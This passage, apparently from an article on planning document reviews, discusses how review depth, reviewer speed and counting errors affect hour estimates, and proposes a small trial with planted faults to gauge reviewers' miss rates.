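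Depth is the input people are most likely to get wrong, because a manager who asks for a "review" could get either a copyedit or a fact-check. The difference between a copyeditor who covers six pages an hour and one who covers seven is small by comparison. Counting mistakes can be just as large, but a quick look at the data usually exposes them. Opening a few of the 1.2 million entries, for example, would have shown that most were fragments of files.

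The formula for hours does not include yield, so planners can easily leave it out, and most of the published rates come without a yield figure.

A short trial on a team's own material can improve its estimate of how fast its reviewers work and give a rough idea of how many faults they miss. If three experts each sorted the same 100 messages, 20 of them with planted faults, the trial would take three to six reviewer-hours at the lawyers' speeds. The same trial with 100 manuscripts would take at least 2,550 hours, so for proofs a team will have to rely much more on figures from elsewhere.
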